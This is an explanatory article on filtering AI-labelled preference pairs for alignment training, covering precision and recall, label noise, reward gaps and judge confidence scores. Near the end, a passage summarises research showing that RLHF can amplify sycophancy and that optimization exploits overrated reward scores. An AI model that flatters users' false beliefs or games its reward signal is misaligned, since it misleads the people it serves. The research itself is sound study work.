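# Trading precision against recall when filtering AI-labelled preference pairs for alignment training

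## AI-labelled preference pairs and what precision and recall mean for them

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label marking which is better. Developers of large language models use these pairs in alignment training, the stage at which a model that can already write fluent text learns which answers people want. Human annotators supplied the first labels, but developers now also get them from a second language model, called the judge, which reads both responses and picks one. A judge is fast and cheap, but its choice often differs from the one people would make, so a large pool of AI-labelled pairs contains many wrong labels.

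Many practitioners filter AI-labelled preference pairs by ranking the labels by how likely each is to be correct and training only on the top of the ranking. Precision is the accuracy of the labels that remain, and recall is the share of all correct labels that the filter keeps. Raising precision usually lowers recall, because no known estimate of correctness cleanly separates right labels from wrong ones, so a stricter filter discards some of both.

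### From prompt to trained model

For each prompt in a collection, the developer samples two or more responses, usually from the model that will be trained. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) drew eight responses per prompt and grouped them at random into four pairs. The judge then labels every pair.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compares reinforcement learning from AI feedback with the older method, which uses human feedback, and describes the labelling step in detail. The researchers, all at Google, took response pairs from existing datasets of Reddit summaries and assistant dialogues and replaced the human labels with labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model. The labelling prompt starts with instructions, sometimes followed by a few worked examples. It then gives the text and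 two candidate responses, and ends with a line such as "Preferred Response=". In some versions, the model first writes out its reasoning about both candidates, and the researchers add that reasoning to the prompt before asking for the verdict.

The verdict is a pair of probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Lee and colleagues take the log-probabilities of two tokens, "1" and "2", and apply a softmax, which exponentiates both numbers and divides each result by the sum of the two. Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.25 and −1.64. Their exponentials are 0.78 and 0.19, and the remaining 0.03 is spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.78 and 0.19 by their sum gives 0.80 for the first response and 0.20 for the second.

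That figure may partly reflect the order in which the responses were presented, because judges, especially small ones, tend to favour a response for its position. The researchers therefore run every pair once in each order and average the results. If the response that scored 0.80 when shown first scores only 0.40 when shown second, its average is 0.60 and the pair receives the soft label [0.6, 0.4]. Rounding this to the hard label [1, 0] records which response won but discards how close the scores were. Closeness is one of several signals that a filter can use to rank labels.

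The labelled pairs then train a reward model, a model that gives each response a single numerical score. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, $\succ$ means "is better than", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, called the reward gap. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being better, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

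Training adjusts the scores to minimise the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels. For the soft label [0.6, 0.4], the loss is lowest when the scores differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. For a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the score of the preferred response rises further above the other. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

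Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss function, which Gao and colleagues use in their experiments, compares a score $s$ for each of the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)}$$

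The set of pairs is $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. In each pair, $y_w$ is the response labelled the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The model being trained gives response $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, and a frozen copy from before preference training gives it probability $\pi_{\text{sft}}(y|x)$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy.

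The expression inside $\sigma$ is again a reward gap. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the reward model's score $r$ with $s$, so a response scores well when the model has become more likely to write it than it was at the start. Before training, the ratio inside the logarithm is 1 for both responses, so the gap is 0 and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.5$, a model that has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's has a gap of 0.69 and a loss of about 0.41. The formula cannot detect a wrong label, which swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$ and makes training push the model towards the worse response.

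Training on AI labels can work about as well as training on human labels. Lee and colleagues compared models trained on each kind of feedback with a baseline trained on neither. For summarization, human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-feedback model 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. For helpful dialogue, the figures were similar, at 63% and 64%. The AI-feedback model did better on harmlessness, with 88% of its responses rated harmless against 76% for the human-feedback model. The researchers estimated that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

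### How often judges disagree with people

The error rate, ε, is the share of labels that disagree with a reference label, usually one human annotator's choice or the majority choice of several. In 2024, Gao and colleagues collected published figures and found error rates for AI judges from about 15% to 41%, depending on the task. Those judges are now several generations old.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives the best recent figures for frontier models. It reports results for the same judges on two datasets. RewardBench designates a better response for each prompt and covers areas such as factuality, mathematics and exact instruction following. PKU-SafeRLHF contains human preferences between answers to safety-related prompts. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 erred on an average of 8% of the RewardBench pairs and 29% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Five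 small open-weight models erred on 34% and 35%, respectively. The frontier models' advantage was much larger on RewardBench, likely because many of its pairs depend on something a strong model can check, while a preference between two passable answers often does not.

Other recent measurements fall mostly at the higher end. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tested Meta's open-weight Muse-Glimmer-30B on the helpfulness labels of the PKU data and on user votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt. The raw judge matched people about 63% of the time on both. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) found GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 equally accurate on two sets of everyday questions, but each set had only 40 pairs, so the figures could easily be off by ten points. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) used older open models and left out ties.

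| Judge | Reference labels | Error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 (average) | RewardBench / PKU-SafeRLHF | 8% / 29% | Hossain and colleagues |
| Three Gemini models (average) | RewardBench / PKU-SafeRLHF | 13% / 35% | Hossain and colleagues |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Arena votes / PKU helpfulness | about 37% / 37% | *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* |
| GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 (each) | Helpful dialogue / Stack Exchange | 25% / 35% | *Towards Spec Learning* |
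| Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models | MT-Bench / Chatbot Arena | 22–27% / 20–25% | Badshah and colleagues |
| PaLM 2 Large, best prompt | Summaries / helpfulness / harmlessness | 22% / 31% / 28% | Lee and colleagues |

All these judges chose between two responses, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. Their scores are not comparable with scores from tests that also allow a tie. For example, *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports that the best judges without special training reach 48–50% accuracy in predicting human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, but those judges had three options.

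The error rate also depends on how the developer asks the judge for a label. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared two methods using judge models from 2023 and 2024. When the judges compared the responses directly, they agreed with people on 51–74% of pairs. When they scored each response separately and the higher-scoring one was taken as preferred, agreement rose to 61–82%. GPT-4's agreement on harmlessness rose from 56% to 79%. Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2's agreement on summaries varied between 70% and 78% when only the prompt changed. A developer therefore cannot look up ε for a given judge and has to measure it on a sample of the pool being filtered.

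Some of the disagreement comes from the human annotators, who agreed with each other only 73–77% of the time when comparing the same summaries, according to an estimate that Lee and colleagues cite. Comparing that range with PaLM 2's 78% favours the model, because the researchers tested it only on summary pairs where the annotator had expressed high confidence. In what follows, "correct" means "in agreement with the reference label", although some reference labels are wrong.

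### Precision, coverage and recall

Precision and recall come from tasks with a natural positive class. In a medical test, the positive class is having the disease, precision is the share of positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of sick patients the test detects. A comparison between two responses has no natural positive class, because swapping their order turns "response 1 is better" into "response 2 is better". If "response 1 is better" counted as the positive class, precision and recall would change with the order of presentation even if the judge picked the same response every time.

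A filter does have a natural positive class, because it makes a decision about labels. It looks for correct ones and keeps what it takes to be correct. Suppose a pool holds $N$ labelled pairs, of which $C$ have correct labels, and the filter keeps $K$ pairs, of which $K_c$ have correct labels. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{K_c}{K}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{K}{N}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{K_c}{C} = \frac{\text{coverage} \times \text{precision}}{C/N}$$

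Precision equals one minus the error rate of the kept set. Coverage is the share of all pairs that the filter keeps, and recall is the share of correctly labelled pairs that it keeps. The last formula links the three through $C/N$, the accuracy of the unfiltered pool. It is useful in practice because a developer can estimate precision and $C/N$ from samples and find coverage by counting the pairs the filter keeps.

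Recall in this sense does not measure the judge's skill. If no labels are filtered out, a judge that is right on 60% of pairs has 100% recall, because every correct label is kept. Published work also uses other names for these quantities. Badshah and colleagues also use "coverage", but they call the error rate among accepted labels the "false discovery rate", a term from statistics. Hossain and colleagues call coverage the "retention rate" and compare filters by their precision at equal retention.

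### An example pool

An invented pool of 100,000 labelled pairs illustrates the trade-off. The judge labels 75% of them correctly, and its 25% error rate is well within the range above. A confidence score, which ranks labels by how likely they are to be correct, divides the pool into four bands. Each band's accuracy is the share of its labels that match reference labels, not a figure reported by the judge.

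| Confidence band | Pairs | Accuracy | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10,000 | 96% | 9,600 | 400 |
| High | 30,000 | 88% | 26,400 | 3,600 |
| Middle | 20,000 | 75% | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Low | 40,000 | 60% | 24,000 | 16,000 |

The developer chooses a cutoff confidence score, discards the pairs below it, and keeps every band above it. Four cutoffs are possible here.

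| Pairs kept | Coverage | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 9,600 | 400 | 96% | 12.8% |
| 40,000 | 40% | 36,000 | 4,000 | 90% | 48% |
| 60,000 | 60% | 51,000 | 9,000 | 85% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 75,000 | 25,000 | 75% | 100% |

Precision is an average over all the pairs above the cutoff, so it doesn't show how weak the pairs just above the cutoff are. Lowering the cutoff to keep 60,000 pairs instead of 40,000 adds 15,000 correct labels and 5,000 wrong ones. The full set of 60,000 is 85% correct, but the 20,000 added pairs are only 75% correct, no better than the unfiltered pool.

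As a baseline, a developer who kept 40,000 pairs at random would expect 30,000 correct labels, for a precision of 75% and a recall of 40%. Selecting the same number by confidence score gives 36,000 correct labels. With a perfect score, all 40,000 labels would be correct, and the developer could keep up to 75,000 pairs without an error. The actual score falls well short of that, mainly because the low band contains 24,000 correct labels, nearly a third of all the correct labels in the pool, along with 64% of the wrong ones.

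## How wrong labels affect reward models and trained models

The harm from wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. If they are random, correct labels on similar pairs outnumber them, so the reward model still learns the right preference, but with smaller reward gaps and a need for more data. If they follow a pattern, such as a judge favouring long answers, the reward model learns that pattern as if it were a human preference, and more data from the same judge does not correct it.

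### How random flips shrink reward gaps

Suppose people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability $P$, and random error flips each label with probability ε, whatever the prompt or the responses. Response 1 can win the label in two ways. Either people prefer it and the label survives, or people prefer response 2 and the label flips. Adding the two probabilities gives the share of labels in its favour:

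$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

A Bradley–Terry reward model with enough data fits $P_\varepsilon$ instead of $P$, so it learns a reward gap of $\ln\frac{P_\varepsilon}{1-P_\varepsilon}$. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for reward models and for the reward gap inside DPO.

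If ε = 0.2 and $P$ = 0.9, the labels favour response 1 in 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74% of cases, and the gap falls from ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, to ln(0.74/0.26), about 1.05. Even if everyone preferred response 1, only 80% of the labels would favour it, so the gap cannot exceed $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is about 1.39 here.

| People who prefer response 1 | True gap | Learned gap, ε = 0.1 | Learned gap, ε = 0.2 | Learned gap, ε = 0.4 |
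|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | none | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

The ceiling exists because the loss gives more weight to labels that the model considers less likely. Each label pulls the gap toward its verdict with a force equal to the probability the model gives the opposite verdict. At a gap of 1.39, the model gives response 1 an 80% chance of being better, so a correct label pulls the gap up with a force of 0.2 and a wrong one pulls it down with a force of 0.8. With four correct labels for every wrong one, the forces cancel and the gap stops growing. Wang and colleagues trained a model on one repeatedly sampled pair, and its probability for the better response settled near 80% with 20% of the labels flipped and near 60% with 40% flipped.

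In this formula, ε is the rate at which labels are flipped, on top of any variation in people's own preferences. It is slightly lower than the error rate a developer would measure against a human majority, because some labels that contradict the majority reflect a real minority view. With ε = 0.2 and $P$ = 0.9, for example, 26% of labels contradict the majority.

As long as ε is below one half, random flips leave the order of the two responses intact: if $P$ is above 50%, so is $P_\varepsilon$. A reward model can therefore rank pairs well although its gaps have collapsed. Reinforcement learning, however, uses the size of the scores as well as their order. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal trained model is

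$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is now the weight of that penalty. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, so a noisy reward model moves the language model less. Lowering $\beta$ compensates only in part, because flips shrink large gaps more than small ones. At ε = 0.2, a gap of 0.41 keeps about 60% of its size and a gap of 4.60 keeps 29%. A lower $\beta$ also magnifies whatever errors remain in the scores.

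### What random flips cost in data

If each label scores +1 when it favours response 1 and −1 when it favours response 2, clean labels average $2P-1$ over many comparable pairs. Noisy labels average $(1-2\varepsilon)(2P-1)$, so flips multiply the signal by $1-2\varepsilon$. When preferences are close to even, the chance variation in an average of $n$ labels is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, with or without flips. The ratio of signal to chance variation is therefore proportional to $(1-2\varepsilon)\sqrt{n}$, and keeping it constant despite the flips takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs. Equivalently, $n$ noisy pairs give about the same ratio as $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean ones.

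By this rule, 10,000 pairs with 10% of labels flipped are worth 6,400 clean pairs. They are worth 3,600 at 20%, 1,600 at 30%, and 400 at 40%. Cutting the error rate from 40% to 30% quadruples the value of the pairs, while cutting it from 20% to 10% raises their value by 78%.

The rule overestimates how much information noisy labels carry about lopsided preferences if the aim is to learn the exact size of a gap. Clean labels on such pairs hardly vary, so flips add proportionally more variation. With $P$ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, 10,000 noisy pairs carry as much statistical information (Fisher information) as about 1,700 clean ones, not the 3,600 the rule gives. If the aim is only to learn which response is better, a lopsided preference provides more signal than needed.

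The same factor appears in a theorem about DPO. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, bound the error in the trained model's parameters by a quantity of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Holding this bound fixed as ε rises requires $n$ to grow as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The proof assumes that flips are independent and share one known rate below one half, and that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. This form of the bound also treats the language model as log-linear, roughly as if training changed only its last layer, and requires the responses in the data to vary along every feature that layer uses. Finally, it applies to a loss corrected for the flip rate, not to plain DPO. The theorem therefore guarantees that a certain amount of data is enough under these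 conditions. It does not show that an ordinary training run follows the rule exactly.

### Why clear preferences survive more noise

How much noise a model can tolerate also depends on how easily it can distinguish the two sides of a preference. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse a simplified task in which each response is a single token. One token is the right answer for half the prompts, and a second token is right for the other half. The model represents each prompt as an embedding, a long list of numbers. Within each half, the embeddings cluster around one direction, and γ measures how tightly.

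The theorem covers DPO and several related losses. If there are $N$ training pairs and

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

then, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most $c\,\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\big)$. Here $d$ is the length of the embedding and $c$ is a constant. Because $d$ runs to thousands in current models, this share is close to zero for tight clusters, even at a high error rate. Rearranging the condition shows that, for loose clusters, $N$ has to grow at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, apart from logarithmic factors. The cost of flips is the one derived above, multiplied by a second cost for poor separation: halving a small γ roughly quadruples the data needed.

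The result assumes that label flips are independent of the content, that the two clusters point in sufficiently different directions, and that their spread follows the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve on the surface of a sphere. It also assumes that training stops early, before the loss has fallen far from its starting value. Im and Li checked some of this on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and found that the lengths of its embeddings varied by less than 1%, as expected if the points lie on a sphere. The theorem is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because a preference between two long answers is much more complex than a choice between two tokens.

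Im and Li fine-tuned all of Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express a particular attitude, with between 0 and 50% of the labels flipped. One dataset concerned willingness to make "acausal trades", which are deals between agents that cannot communicate. The other concerned desire to remove safety precautions. The average embeddings of the two sides were 18.3 units apart in the first dataset and 5.1 in the second. Accuracy on the well-separated dataset held up to a much higher flip rate. On the other, it soon began to fall almost linearly towards 50%. The pattern was the same for DPO and two other losses.

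Separation depends on the model as well as the data. An instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model separated both datasets better and tolerated more flipped labels, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them worse and tolerated fewer. So a developer cannot determine a safe error rate from the dataset alone.

An older experiment on summaries supports the same conclusion for human labels. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained 13-billion-parameter reward models on sets of 2,000 comparisons. The model trained on the pairs with the least agreement between annotators learned more slowly than the others and ended up clearly less accurate. Such pairs have both noisier labels and smaller differences in quality, so the result could be due to either or both.

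### Measured losses

Researchers usually measure the effect of noise by flipping labels in an existing dataset. These datasets already contain errors, so even the "0% flipped" condition includes wrong labels, and the new flips correct some of them. If 25% of labels are wrong and a researcher flips a random 20% of all labels, the error rate rises to 35%, not 45%.

Wang and colleagues report recent results for two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B. They tested each reward model by having it choose the best of 20 answers from the starting model, then comparing that answer with the starting model's default answer. They tested DPO by comparing the trained model's answers with the starting model's. GPT-5 judged both comparisons.

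| Model and task | Reward model's win rate at 0 / 20 / 40% flips | DPO win rate at 0 / 20 / 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0 / 78.3 / 69.7% | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4 / 76.4 / 69.1% | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4 / 55.5 / 43.9% | 75.4 / 68.2 / 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3 / 76.2 / 63.3% | 73.9 / 65.4 / 54.5% |

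Raising the share of flipped labels from 0 to 20% lowered performance by 2 to 9 points, and raising it from 20 to 40% lowered it by another 7 to 13. The second drop was larger in all eight cases. This fits the rule above, by which the first increase removes 64% of the pairs' value and the second removes 89% of what is left. At 40% flips, the Qwen reward model for dialogue did worse than no selection, since the answer it scored highest out of 20 lost to the default answer more often than it won.

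An earlier experiment produced a curve of the same shape. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023, on a public set of about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic. They checked how often the trained model's reward was higher for the response that people had chosen. This accuracy fell from 63.63% with no added label flips to 61.28% with 20% flipped and 55.23% with 40% flipped. The trained model's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 54% to 49%. The starting accuracy was low partly because the test labels contained errors too.

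Reward models can keep much of their accuracy even with heavier label noise, at least on easy comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced labels with random ones, roughly half of which would be correct by chance. A Llama-3.1-8B reward model scored 80% on RewardBench after 25% of its labels had been replaced, 72% after 75%, and 53%, close to chance, after all of them. As replacement rose from 25% to 75%, accuracy on ordinary chat pairs fell from 93% to 87%. On deliberately tricky chat pairs it fell from 68% to 55%, in line with Im and Li's finding about separation. Some category scores rose and fell as noise increased, so small differences between them mean little.

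### Optimizing against a noisy reward model

Measuring a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can miss damage that appears once a developer optimizes against the model. Optimization searches for high-scoring responses, and some of these score well because the reward model overrates them. Over-optimization occurs when the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. A simple way to study it is best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger optimization.

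Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped up to half the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data and trained reward models of two sizes. The average reward gap halved at 16% flips for the 86-million-parameter model and at 33% for the 2-billion-parameter model. The formula above predicts halving at 25% flips for small gaps and at a lower rate for larger ones, so the measurements fall on either side of the theory. Accuracy was a poor indicator of the shrinking gap, since the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at 10% flips and 4.5 points at 30%.

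Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The model trained without added flips stood in for true quality. The benefit of selection shrank as flips increased and vanished at 50%. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its selections higher scores as the number of responses grew. Taking the maximum over more responses raises the score whatever the score measures, so a rising score is not evidence of improvement. The exact sizes of the losses are less reliable because the model used to judge quality was trained on the same noisy dataset.

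*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a stronger standard and also varied the amount of data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human preferences and labelled up to 300,000 pairs, on which the researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each model, they found the N, up to 8,192, at which true reward peaked. The peak rose in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs, which grows very slowly once $M$ is large. They then repeated the experiment for the two smaller model sizes with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, so that 33.6% of the labels differed from the clean ones. The peak followed the same kind of curve, though less closely.

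The researchers suggest that when labels are noisy, it takes more pairs for the errors to average out and the curve to become clear. Their noise was milder than uniform random flips at the same rate, because under the Bradley–Terry formula most disagreement falls on pairs with similar rewards, where a mistake loses little reward. Their theory also implies that the safe amount of optimization grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so a developer with less data should stop optimizing sooner.

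Even modest label noise noticeably lowers true reward when reinforcement learning is used instead of best-of-N. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes training runs against a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model with 15% label noise. Every algorithm tested, including the one designed to prevent over-optimization, achieved lower true reward than in the runs without added noise.

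### Errors that follow a pattern

The results so far mostly concern errors that are unrelated to content, but real judges err more often on some pairs than on others. Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively, choosing either the pairs with the largest reward gaps or those with the smallest. Flipping the pairs with the largest gaps changed how the reward model ranked 23% of test pairs, close to the 20% for random flips. Flipping those with the smallest gaps changed 40%. The test is harsher than real conditions because it reversed every label in the chosen group, while a judge that cannot separate two close answers would still be right about half the time. Still, it shows that the overall error rate is not enough to predict the damage.

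Labelling errors do the most lasting harm when they consistently favour a feature that people do not value. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model learns to give the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More labels from the same judge make the estimate of that bonus more precise but do not remove it.

Optimization then amplifies the bonus. Suppose that half of the starting model's answers are long and that length has no connection with quality. Training multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, according to the formula for the ideal trained model. At $\beta$ = 1, the share of long answers rises to 60%, which only reproduces the judge's bias. The share rises to 69% at $\beta$ = 0.5 and to 98% at $\beta$ = 0.1.

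Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Let $g$ equal 1 if a response shows some unwanted behaviour and 0 if it does not. The ideal trained model changes the frequency of that behaviour by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{sft}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{sft}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{sft}}}\!\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

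The covariance is positive when the behaviour is over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring responses, and training then makes the behaviour more common. Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. If annotators tend to prefer agreeable answers, the reward model can learn to score agreement above correction, and stronger optimization can then make sycophancy more common. In their experiments, agreement often earned a higher reward than correction, and the gap predicted which way behaviour shifted. The effect is small if the starting model almost never shows the behaviour, because training then has few examples to amplify.

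*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compares the effects of random and consistent rating errors on a model that combines scores from several judges to predict human ratings. Random errors of up to 3 points in the training ratings did less harm than consistent shifts of up to 2 points. Raters who used too narrow a range of the scale did the most harm. These results apply only partly to preference pairs, because a consistent shift affects a comparison only if it favours one response over the other.

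Developers can turn some systematic errors into random ones. For example, if they shuffle the order of the responses, a judge's position bias favours good and bad responses equally often, so the errors it causes act like random label flips. Shuffling doesn't remove a bias toward longer responses, because a response's length doesn't depend on its position.

Random flips may also make a reward model rely more on existing biases. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no added flips to 0.29 with 30% flips. One possible explanation is that flips shrink the large score gaps between good and bad answers more than they shrink a small bonus for length, so the bonus gains relative weight. At 50% flips, the labels contained no information, yet the reward model still tended to rank responses by length, which must have come from the model or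 the training process.

Once a reward model has learned a bias, subtracting it from the score may only replace it with another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a penalty for long responses. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. They also reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases from preference learning and found too little reported evidence to rule out such a substitution for any of them.

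## Scoring how far each label can be trusted

A filter can only remove wrong labels that its confidence score ranks below the correct ones. In the example pool of 100,000 pairs, keeping the top 40,000 gave 90% precision and 48% recall. If a better score put 54,000 correct labels and 6,000 wrong ones at the top, the developer could keep those 60,000 pairs at the same precision and raise recall to 72%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) likewise argues that a judge that abstains when unsure has to withhold fewer verdicts at a given error rate when its score better separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

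### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is well calibrated if its values match the observed accuracy, so that labels with a score of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ labels into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

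Here $|B_m|$ is the number of labels in bin $m$. The four bands in the example pool have accuracies of 96%, 88%, 75% and 60%. If the judge's average confidences in those bands are 0.99, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.85, the gaps are 0.03, 0.09, 0.18 and 0.25, and the ECE is about 0.17.

Ranking is a separate quality, usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance. The four bands of the example pool have an AUROC of 0.70 if labels in the same band count as tied.

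A score can do well on either ECE or AUROC and badly on the other. If the judge gave every pair in the example pool a confidence of 0.75, its ECE would be zero, because 75% of the labels are correct. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and no cutoff could separate any correct label from a wrong one.

Calibration matters most when a developer treats the scores as accurate probabilities. With the overconfident judge above, a developer who wanted 90% precision and set the cutoff at 0.90 would keep the top three bands and get 85%. A developer with a calibration set doesn't need accurate probabilities, because they can use the trusted labels to find the cutoff that reaches 90%. Correcting the four confidences to 0.96, 0.88, 0.75 and 0.60 would bring the ECE to zero but would not change the ranking of the pairs. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, state the general rule that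 a strictly increasing transformation of a score cannot change its AUROC. When the cutoff is chosen from data, only a better ranking can raise recall at a given precision.

AUROC averages over the whole ranking, but a filter's results depend on how many wrong labels lie above one cutoff. Two scores with the same AUROC can therefore give different recall at 90% precision.

### The judge's own probability

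The confidence score that takes the least extra compute is the larger of the two verdict token probabilities described earlier. The model already computes these when it produces the label, but the developer needs access to them, which some commercial services don't provide.

These probabilities are often far too extreme. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a study built around GPT-5 as a judge, examined confidence on 490 pairs of answers to Chatbot Arena prompts. Answer A won 61% of the time where the token probability that it was better averaged 0.98, and 31% of the time where that probability averaged 0.03. Most of the probabilities were near 0 or 1, so they also gave little basis for ranking confident verdicts.

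Judges that write out their reasoning first make this problem worse. The reasoning may already name the winner before the judge reaches the verdict token, and the token's probability then mostly measures whether the verdict repeats the reasoning. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this bias in multiple-choice answers. To avoid it, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) interrupted reasoning models on some tasks after 95% of the reasoning, asked for an immediate answer, and used the probabilities at that point.

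### Stated confidence

A developer can instead ask the judge to rate its confidence, for example from 0 to 1. This works with any model, including those whose token probabilities are unavailable. But the judge tends to give high ratings to almost everything, and the ratings may have little connection with whether a particular verdict is right.

In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues tested stated confidence with four open judges on three benchmarks. Its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.50 in all twelve cases, no better than ranking the labels at random. Yet its ECE was often lower than that of every other score they tried. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, stated confidence had the best calibration but the worst ranking, so a developer who chose a score by ECE alone would have picked one that was useless for filtering.

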